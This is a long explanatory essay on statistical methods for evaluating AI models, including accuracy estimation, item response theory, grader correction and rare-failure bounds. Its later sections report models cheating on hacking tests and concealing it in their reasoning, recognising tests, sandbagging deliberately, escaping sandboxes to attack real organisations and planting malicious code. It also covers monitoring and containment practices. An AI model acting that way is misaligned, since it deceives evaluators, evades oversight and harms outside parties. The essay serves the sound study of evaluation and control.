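A percentage score can also refer to either of two kinds of accuracy. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. Safety testers usually want generalized accuracy, because an attacker won't ask the benchmark's questions.

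The report estimates generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple model of this type is

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ + uⱼ, where uⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that model i answers question j correctly, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. θᵢ is the model's ability, and uⱼ is the question's easiness, which the statistical model treats as a random draw from a bell curve with spread σ. Benchmark accuracy is the average chance over the questions testers used, while generalized accuracy is the average over the whole curve, including questions nobody has written. With θ = 1 and σ = 2, a model has a 73% chance on a question of average difficulty but a generalized accuracy of only about 65%.

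Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the data do not support the claim that one model in such a pair is better at science.

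The mixed model gave similar estimates to a plain average but narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that question difficulty follows a bell curve. A benchmark with many trivial questions and a few nearly impossible ones would not fit that curve well, though testers can check for this.

The method also estimates how hard each question was for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. People and models may find different things hard, or the labels may be wrong. Either way, a safety test may be wrong to conclude that a model can't do tasks people rate as hard just because it fails tasks they rate as easy.

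### More questions or more repeats

A model's results vary because its success rate differs from one question to another (between-item variance) and because it answers the same question inconsistently (within-item variance). NIST's summary describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the task about simple tables of data, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or wrong. On the task about logical arguments, they were less consistent on each question, but their success rates differed less from one question to another.

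With n questions and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

variance = between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (nK)

A tester with a fixed budget can use this formula to plan a test. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time has an expected total variance of 0.24, which might split into 0.15 between items and 0.09 within items. With 500 runs, asking 50 questions ten times each gives a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, while asking 500 questions once each gives 2.2 points. Repeating the 50 questions indefinitely would only reduce the error to 5.5 points.

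Testers often mistakenly treat ten runs of the same 50 questions as 500 independent results, which makes the standard error appear to be 2.2 points when it is really 5.6. If the tester cares only about those 50 questions, the between-item term disappears and the error is 1.3 points, but the result no longer applies to other questions.

Writing a new question may cost far more than running an existing one again, especially if it needs a virologist or a purpose-built network, so testers in those domains often have to accept wide intervals for generalized accuracy. Testers also need repeat runs to measure a model's consistency.

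Questions can also overlap. If 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 67 independent questions, and the standard error rises from 3.5 to 6.0 points. Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* uses software to find groups of similar prompts and accounts for them in the statistics. On tests of resistance to attack, this reduced the average error of the estimates by 4 to 73%.

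### Small groups of results

Testers often want a score for each topic as well as for the whole test, but each topic has only a small number of results. According to Luettgau and colleagues, conventional methods need at least 20 to 30 results per group, but a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. Their method, HiBayES, improves the estimate for each topic by using the model's results on related topics, which they call partial pooling.

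A simplified calculation shows the idea:

estimate = w × topic score + (1 − w) × average over all topics

w = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

The spread is how much true success rates vary between topics. Suppose a model averages 40% over all topics, the spread is 15 points, and the model gets five of six questions right on one topic, or 83%. The standard error for six questions is about 20 points, so w, the weight on the topic's own score, is 0.36 and the estimate is 56%. With more questions on the topic, w would approach 1 and the overall average would hardly affect the estimate.

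A drawback for safety testing is that if a model really is unusually good at one dangerous procedure, pooling pulls that score down towards the others. Testers should therefore do extra runs on the topics that matter most in their threat model.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the hierarchical method with simpler ones. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates and could show differences between models that weren't real. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results, accounts for the grouping, but its estimates changed a good deal with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical method's estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

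### Stopping a test early

Most testers decide in advance how many times to run each task, so they keep running it after the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that recalculates the uncertainty interval as results arrive and stops the test when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the test runs to its full planned length. The tool can end the repeats of one task or the sampling of a whole group of tasks.

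Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes an example with 200 items, each repeated ten times, in which the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. Much of this saving probably comes from the ten repeats. With the variances used above, cutting ten repeats to one would save 90% of the runs and raise the standard error only from 2.8 to 3.5 points. An evaluator who had planned two runs of each task would save much less. The tests used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, not the long agent tasks for which savings matter most.

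Stopping a test early is riskiest when successes are rare. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 67% chance of failing 20 times in a row, which could make its success rate look precisely known and close to zero. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%. AISI suggests trying the tool on finished evaluations first, then running it alongside a normal test without letting it stop the test.

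Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, make a similar proposal for model evaluation in general, with stopping rules that depend on the purpose of the test. For example, ranking two close competitors takes more data than choosing the best of several very different models.

### Giving questions different weights

Testers can also save runs by choosing questions that separate models well. A fuller version of the item response curve from the RAND biology study adds each question's discrimination, a, to the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

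chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A question with a larger discrimination parameter, a, more sharply separates models just above its difficulty from those just below it. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, the question provides a²p(1 − p) units of information about the model's ability. For the same a, a question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides about 13 times as much information as one it has a 98% chance of answering correctly.

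Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used this theory to shorten eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions, which they had given to 192 language models. Three fixed tests of 25 questions each came close to the results of the full set. They also tried adaptive testing, which chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. With about ten questions per benchmark, it estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random questions did, and it cost 97 to 99% less than running the whole benchmark.

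They also found that these benchmarks measured three broad tendencies: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that scored higher on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests tended to score lower on two that reward refusing harmful ones. Averaging the three into one safety score could therefore hide the fact that a model refuses almost everything.

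These were tests of behaviour, and the method needs more care when testing for dangerous abilities. A question that every earlier model failed doesn't help distinguish those models, so a program that selects informative questions will probably drop it. But a new model's first success on such a question may be what a safety tester is looking for.

*Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same number of right answers can get different ability estimates if the questions they failed differ in discrimination. These estimates may measure underlying ability better than plain scores do, but they are harder to explain to someone who has to decide on a release.

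### Linking different tests

Item response theory can put models on one scale even if they took different tests, as *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) explains. If one model gets 80% on an easy set and another gets 60% on a hard set, testers can't tell from the scores alone which model is better. If the two sets share some questions, or other models have taken both, testers can estimate how much harder the second set is and adjust for it. This is useful when questions leak and testers have to replace them.

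A link between two tests' scales is uncertain when it rests on only a few models. Costa had only seven systems for linking METR's old and new task suites, and estimates that it would take about 31 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% stretch in the scale. The estimated relationship between two tests can also depend on how testers express the scores. For six models that took both the MMLU knowledge test and its harder successor, the slope was close to 1 on a log-odds scale, about 1.3 in plain percentages and about 2 on a logarithmic scale.

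Item response theory comes from human testing, where thousands of people may answer a few dozen questions. AI benchmarks usually have thousands of questions and far fewer models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of estimating the theory's parameters across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could be too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question difficulties when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

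The Stanford AIMS Lab is more positive, reporting that the standard statistical models fit AI benchmark data well. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a curve can have the right shape while its exact values remain uncertain. The approach looks sound for an academic benchmark with 192 AI models, but a government institute that has run a private weapons test on a dozen related ones should be much more cautious. For small groups, *CalibratedRubric* (2026) describes sensible precautions, including comparing the fuller statistical model with one that omits the discrimination parameter and reporting intervals instead of single estimates. Rivera and colleagues add that future AI models will need a new calibration.

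### When a model does the marking

Many tasks have no answer key that a program can check against, so testers use a second language model to grade the answers. Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a low score. If 10% of a model's answers are dangerous, and the grader correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous answers and 90% of the harmless ones, it will flag 9% of all answers correctly and another 9% wrongly. The measured rate will then be 18%. Adding more questions won't remove this error.

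Testers can check the grader by having experts mark a random sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. The percentage of agreement is a poor summary when one verdict is rare, since a grader that called every answer harmless would agree with the experts 90% of the time in this example. A better measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

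For the grader that never flags anything, κ is zero. Testers should also report how often the grader misses dangerous answers and how often it flags harmless ones. Estimating these rates requires enough answers of each type. If a sample of 200 answers includes 20 dangerous ones and the grader catches 18 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

The experts' marks can then correct the score:

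corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers + average of (expert mark − grader's mark) on the sample

With 2,000 answers and 200 checked by experts, the 18% would fall to about 10%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The experts' 200 marks alone would have a standard error of 2.1 points, so a grader this poor adds no precision. A grader that was right 98% of the time on both kinds of answer would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points.

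AISI has a statistical method that estimates the tested model's performance and the grader's quality at the same time. This kind of method can account for how strict each grader is, but it still needs some grades from humans to establish the right standard.

Taking a majority vote among several graders helps less than it seems to, because language models share training data and conventions. *CalibratedRubric* warns that they can therefore make the same errors, which makes agreement look like accuracy. Changing the grader can also change the results. Costa cites work in which a different grading model gave the same answers different scores. When testers upgrade a grader, they should have it re-mark some old answers before they compare new models with earlier ones.

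### The same average with different reliability

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed. One may always succeed on 60% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, while another may have a 60% chance of success on every task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 60% of tasks and the second on about 8%.

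Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of difference. They tested 15 models released over 24 months (14 in an earlier version of the paper), using twelve metrics in four groups. Each agent attempted every task five times on GAIA, a set of 165 general research tasks, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service.

| Group | What the researchers measured | What they found |
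|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Low for outcomes in all models; the types of action varied less than their order |
| Robustness | Loss of accuracy after tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results | Confidence levels became more accurate, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
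| Safety | How often an agent broke a rule, and how serious the result was | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations |

Overall reliability, the average of the first three groups, improved only a little over the period, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

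The study measures how consistent outcomes are by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaging over tasks. A task scores 1 if every attempt has the same result and 0 if the attempts split evenly. With only five attempts per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would still average 0.2, so the metric makes inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. The study also used only two benchmarks and one kind of scaffolding for each.

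Errors in a benchmark can also distort these metrics. Earlier work had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Leaving out the faulty tasks improved predictability for almost every agent, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission from researchers at Princeton, argues that developers can target failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that occur on different tasks from run to run. In a misuse test, though, a model's inconsistency is only slightly reassuring if the attacker can try again.

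### Failures too rare to sample

Averages are least useful when a few failures cause most of the harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common for agents, whose failures are mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic. If an agent deletes a company's database once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A million tasks in ordinary use would produce about 1,000 deletions.

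When a test of n runs finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 runs without a failure. At AISI's illustrative cost of $10 per hacking attempt, those runs would cost $300,000 for a single type of failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such an error. Safety engineers in such industries also analyse how a system could fail. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of possible failures in reactors.

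Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that a good average can't hide rare but serious failures. But their safety score is 1 minus the frequency of violations multiplied by their average severity, with low severity counted as 0.25 and high severity as 1. An agent that commits high-severity violations in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits low-severity violations in 4%. A release committee would need to see the number of failures at each level of severity.

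The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If a tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures, the model could still regularly fail in up to about 10% of all scenarios of that kind, because the tester has sampled only 30 of them. Treating the 3,000 runs as independent would give an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate.

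## When a model recognises, cheats or escapes a test

A confidence interval accounts for errors due to chance, but not for a model that already knows the answers, breaks the rules to reach them, behaves differently because it recognises the test, or acts on real computers outside the test. More questions or repeat runs won't correct these problems, so testers need other ways to find them.

### Answers the model has already seen

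Test questions can enter a model's training data when somebody posts them online and a developer later collects the page along with billions of others. Researchers call this contamination. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. If it has memorised a share m of the questions and gets a share p of the others right, then

score = m + (1 − m) × p

A model that can solve 40% of unfamiliar questions but has memorised 30% of the test will score 58%. A tester who doesn't know how much of the test was memorised can't work out the 40% from the score, and a search of the training data for exact copies would miss reworded or translated questions.

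The usual remedy is held-out items, which testers keep private or write after the model's training cutoff. A much lower score on these items than on public ones suggests contamination. GPT-6 Astra may be an example, since it scored much lower on newer flaws than on the original ExploitBench. NIST began testing models on withheld data in July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

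Keeping a test private makes it harder for outsiders to check. Researchers could find the mistakes in τ-bench's airline tasks because those tasks are public. Outsiders can't see whether a private test's answer key is wrong or whether the testers dropped awkward questions after seeing the results. Private questions also don't stay private for ever, because testing a developer's hosted model means sending the questions to the developer's computers. Testers can show the full set to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish questions once they have replaced them, but the public still can't repeat the current test.

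Holding items out of training also doesn't help if an agent can look up the answers during the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents found solutions to hacking challenges on blogs or went to the website that stored the benchmark's data. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While working on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions looked like they came from a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. Its score on those questions reflected real research skill, but not the kind the test was meant to measure.

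### How often models cheat

AISI counts a model's shortcut as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat in its hacking challenges without being prompted. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked systems that weren't the target, and some probed the testing software for the answer.

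The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If each model had 475 runs, which fits all five percentages, the 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview has a standard error of about 2 points and is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. All these comparisons are less certain if the runs include repeated attempts at the same challenges.

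The rates are lower bounds, because AISI used a language model as a monitor to find the attempts and it may have missed some. The ranking could also be wrong if the monitor missed a much larger share of one model's attempts than of another's. For example, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would have roughly equal true rates if the monitor caught nine in ten of GPT-5.4's attempts but only half of Mythos Preview's.

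More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI concludes that training methods substantially influence cheating. Attempts to cheat also don't always succeed. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of their knowledge, undetected cheating hasn't inflated any of these results.

Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. Models didn't consistently admit to their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Misunderstanding of the rules may explain some of this. The chain of thought wasn't reliable either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then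 took it anyway.

A faulty test can provoke this behaviour. AISI once misconfigured a challenge, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

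Cheating can make a measurement almost useless even when testers detect it, because they still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffolding.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on the other four. If these attempts alone determined the time horizon, with the steepness b in METR's curve set to 1, the horizon would be 16 × p / (1 − p) hours, where p is the success rate. The table compares this example with METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, as R&D World reports them:

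| How testers count cheating | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's value for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 30% | 7 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all (they discard the attempts) | 50% | 16 hours | 71 hours |
| As success | 70% | 37 hours | Over 270 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly, so the rule can make a capable model look weaker and therefore safer. Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's ability, because it credits the model with work it didn't do.

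Discarding the cheating attempts leaves too high a share of successes if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. It also removed much of METR's data on long tasks, which left a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

A better remedy is to close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and rerun the affected tasks, although the model may find new loopholes. Outsiders also need permission to report such problems. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the results. The post is unflattering to OpenAI, so the review evidently didn't suppress the main finding, but readers can't tell whether it changed anything else.

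### Stated and unstated awareness

A model shows stated evaluation awareness when it writes, in its answer or chain of thought, that it seems to be in a test. Awareness can also be unstated, and researchers then have to look for it in the model's internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite examples of both from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 stated that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. In separate work on models' internal states, Anthropic found signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users agreed to share, the figure was under 1%.

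These percentages come from different tests, so subtracting 9 from 26 doesn't give the share of awareness that models leave unstated. But they suggest that a tester who searches transcripts for phrases such as "this is a test" will miss many cases. Signs that a model recognised a test also don't establish that it behaved differently as a result.

Sometimes the cue that reveals a test is obvious. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers discovered this only later. Such a cue is easy to remove, but the general shape of a test is much harder to hide because real users seldom bring a model a neat problem with one hidden flag.

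OpenAI and Apollo Research provide the most direct evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. They trained models not to scheme, meaning not to act covertly against what their developers or users want. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they added such reasoning. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore came from models recognising the test. The experiment can't show how large the remaining improvement would be in ordinary use, because the researchers suppressed this reasoning only within tests.

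### What a test result can still support

*The Evaluation Differential* turns this problem into a quantity that testers could measure:

ED = rate of a behaviour in test-like settings − rate in settings like ordinary use

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that an average score can't reveal whether a model's misbehaviour depends on the setting. One model might always misbehave in test-like settings and never elsewhere, while another misbehaves half the time everywhere. If half the settings are test-like, both models average 50%. Most evaluations have a bigger problem, because they include only test-like settings.

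The paper's main practical point is that such a difference weakens some conclusions more than others. A model that writes a working attack during a test can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often it would do something in ordinary use is less secure. The least secure claim is that a bad behaviour stays below some limit, because a model that recognises the test may suppress that behaviour. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the acceptable limit is 10%. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in ordinary use, the true rate is 25% and the model exceeds the limit.

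Vishwarupe and colleagues propose estimating how differently a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use by running the same tasks again in settings that resemble ordinary use. Testers would then remove suspected cues one at a time to see which of them change the behaviour. Independent raters would check how easily they can tell the two settings apart. If the testers can't measure the difference in behaviour, they should say so and limit their claims.

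This advice is sensible, but the hardest part is constructing the second setting. Raters may miss cues that a model picks up, ordinary use varies a great deal, and some tasks exist only as tests. Rare behaviours also need many runs. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate requires about 2,300 runs in each setting. The paper applies its method to three published cases but doesn't measure the difference in any of them. It also acknowledges that developers could, deliberately or not, train models to behave well under a known list of cues but remain unreliable elsewhere.

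### Deliberate underperformance

Awareness of being tested damages a capability test most if the model uses it to sandbag. Kirgis and colleagues quote a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty and that it should answer some incorrectly. The reason was visible in that transcript, but a model that gives plausible wrong answers without stating its reason looks much like one that doesn't know the subject.

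To study how to detect sandbagging, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an AISI exercise in which a red team trained models to do badly unless they received a password, and a blue team had to identify those models. Testing a model with the password showed that it still had the ability after training. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions.

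The significance test uses only the questions where the password changed the result. If the password turns 15 wrong answers into right ones and 5 right answers into wrong ones, the gain is 10 points and would occur by luck about 4% of the time. With 16 answers corrected and 6 made wrong, the gain is the same, but the probability is slightly above the usual 5% limit.

The red team could also build harmless models designed to look suspicious. This made the exercise more realistic, because the blue team could not succeed simply by accusing every model. Developers testing real models also need to avoid false accusations, which could delay a release for no reason. If a detection method produces many of them, people at the company will soon stop trusting it.

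Two features of the exercise limit how far its results apply to other models. The researchers trained the models to underperform, so the models didn't have to choose to do so. And a tester examining an unfamiliar model has no password to unlock its full ability. The tester can look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones of the same kind, or can fine-tune the model on correct answers. Neither method proves that a model was hiding an ability, because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for models, and fine-tuning can teach a model something new.

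### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, several cyber evaluations affected organisations that had no part in them. The models escaped the tests in different ways, so the remedies differ.

OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown flaw in the surrounding software, then broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The security analyst Rich Mogull, quoted in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, doesn't think the incident discredits sandboxes, the sealed environments in which testers run untrusted software. He saw "a sandbox with a hole" and a system that seemed to have no monitoring.

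In other cases, the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the model didn't have to break out. Irregular supplied OpenAI with a test that both companies believed was isolated. The name of an invented target happened to match a real website, and the model attacked that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from the test environments of outside partners. Two of the organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed. Irregular later found that one faulty scenario had caused the problems its customers disclosed.

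Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, so a developer could run thousands of tests without seeing one. The cases are also less independent than they look because they share a scenario, and one supplier's mistake can affect several companies' tests at once. SC Media's columnist argues that customers should have a contractual right to learn whether a fault found later affected their runs. This information would help with measurement as well as security, because a model that can reach the internet when testers think it can't may also have looked up the answers.

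AISI's *Incident Report* describes yet another cause. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape. The institute was comparing two practice networks in 122 runs with seven models. An agent that couldn't solve its task tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

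Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the models, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Some instructions also wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution, but this can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, since agents also took them in some runs where they had what they needed.

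### Realism and containment

AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it and because agents need to download tools. Without it, an agent might fail only because it lacks a common program. Isolation can also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. But a more realistic environment lets a model do more harm when it exceeds its instructions.

Testers can avoid part of this conflict by supplying copies of the tools and websites a task needs, or by allowing connections only to an approved list of addresses. Both measures still remove some routes that an attacker could use, so a contained test may understate what a model can do. Testers can also tell the agent to leave real people alone, but a propensity evaluation then measures how well the model obeys that instruction, not what it would do without it.

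AISI has decided that its staff must justify internet access for each cyber test instead of treating it as the default. It is also adding checks that every task has a permitted solution, and monitoring that can block actions while a test runs.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", so the document refers to an "SI control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines this as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The word "implicit" matters because AISI hadn't told its agents not to approach real people.

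Under the practices, organisations should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their environment. Agents should have only the access they need, on single-use machines, with network traffic limited to an approved list and routed through a monitored gateway. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that training runs and evaluations should start only if senior leaders accept the risk. Monitors should watch the model, its scaffolding, the computer and the network, and agents shouldn't be able to tamper with the monitors.

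After an incident, the operator should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. Before restarting, it should check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, the operator should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect, according to National Law Review. A model that is penalised when its misconduct is detected could learn to hide its misconduct rather than stop it.

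An executive at the security company Mitiga criticises the document in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts about 30 unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outsider. The guidance is written mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and is less helpful to those the agents might attack. He also cites long delays, including the 84 days OpenAI took to notify Australia of a breach. The practices include notifying affected parties, but they are voluntary, and operators can't notify anyone about incidents they haven't found.

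### Reading the transcripts

Most of these problems leave traces in transcripts, or logs, which record an agent's instructions, messages, actions and results. A pass-or-fail score omits these details, so Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers can't trust agent scores without reading logs, though they don't claim that logs are enough. They found that τ-bench's airline results understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents could solve a task five times out of five, because the tasks contained errors and ambiguities.

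Testers can't read every transcript, and reading a random sample can miss rare events. Someone who reads 50 transcripts at random has a 61% chance of missing a form of cheating that occurs in 1% of them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISSI, METR and other organisations, recommends looking first at suspicious cases. These include successes in very few steps, runs that hit a limit and tasks where repeated attempts gave very different results.

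Programs called scanners can then search the rest. In the guide's worked example, models did unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges, and the researchers found transcripts where agents had refused a step as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" caught a few more refusals but missed those phrased differently. A language model can recognise more varied wording, but people still have to check its results against examples they have marked themselves. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, published under the US centre's earlier name, describes how the centre used such tools to find and fix cheating in its own tests.

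The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on what a scanner is used for. If it looks for a rare and serious event, such as a deleted database, it should miss as little as possible, because people can check a handful of false alarms. If it measures how often a model cheats, false alarms matter as much as misses, since both change the measured rate.

Longer tests make all of this harder. *Transect* (2026) describes software that turns long transcripts into reports linked to the original record. In one of its examples, most tokens came from subagents that wrote and reviewed a manuscript over several rounds. A reviewer who sampled that transcript at random would mostly see editing and could easily miss the decisions that shaped the result. The record may also be incomplete. If the model wrote no reasoning before an action, a reviewer can see what it did but not why.

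Even a full transcript gives only a hypothesis about why an agent failed. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing the hypothesis by changing one message, tool result or decision and rerunning the agent from that point. Agents vary from run to run, so a single success after the change could be luck. If a correction raises an agent's success rate from 30% to 60%, testers need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

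## Testing safeguards and deciding on release

A developer can still release a model that has a dangerous ability. It first compares the test results with its capability thresholds. If the model has crossed one, or might have, the developer tests whether safeguards would stop people from using that ability and judges how much risk remains. It can then release the model, restrict some functions or some customers' access, delay the launch while it improves the safeguards, or withhold the model.

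OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model at the High threshold. At the Critical threshold, it also requires them during development. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic's senior executives, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, have a chance to veto big advances in capability.

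### Refusals and filters

To test a safeguard, evaluators send harmful requests and count how many the model refuses. They also need to send similar but harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Suppose one in 10,000 biology requests is dangerous, and a safeguard blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the rest. Out of a million biology requests, it would stop 95 dangerous ones, let 5 through and block about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter safeguard would usually catch more dangerous requests but also turn away more students and researchers.

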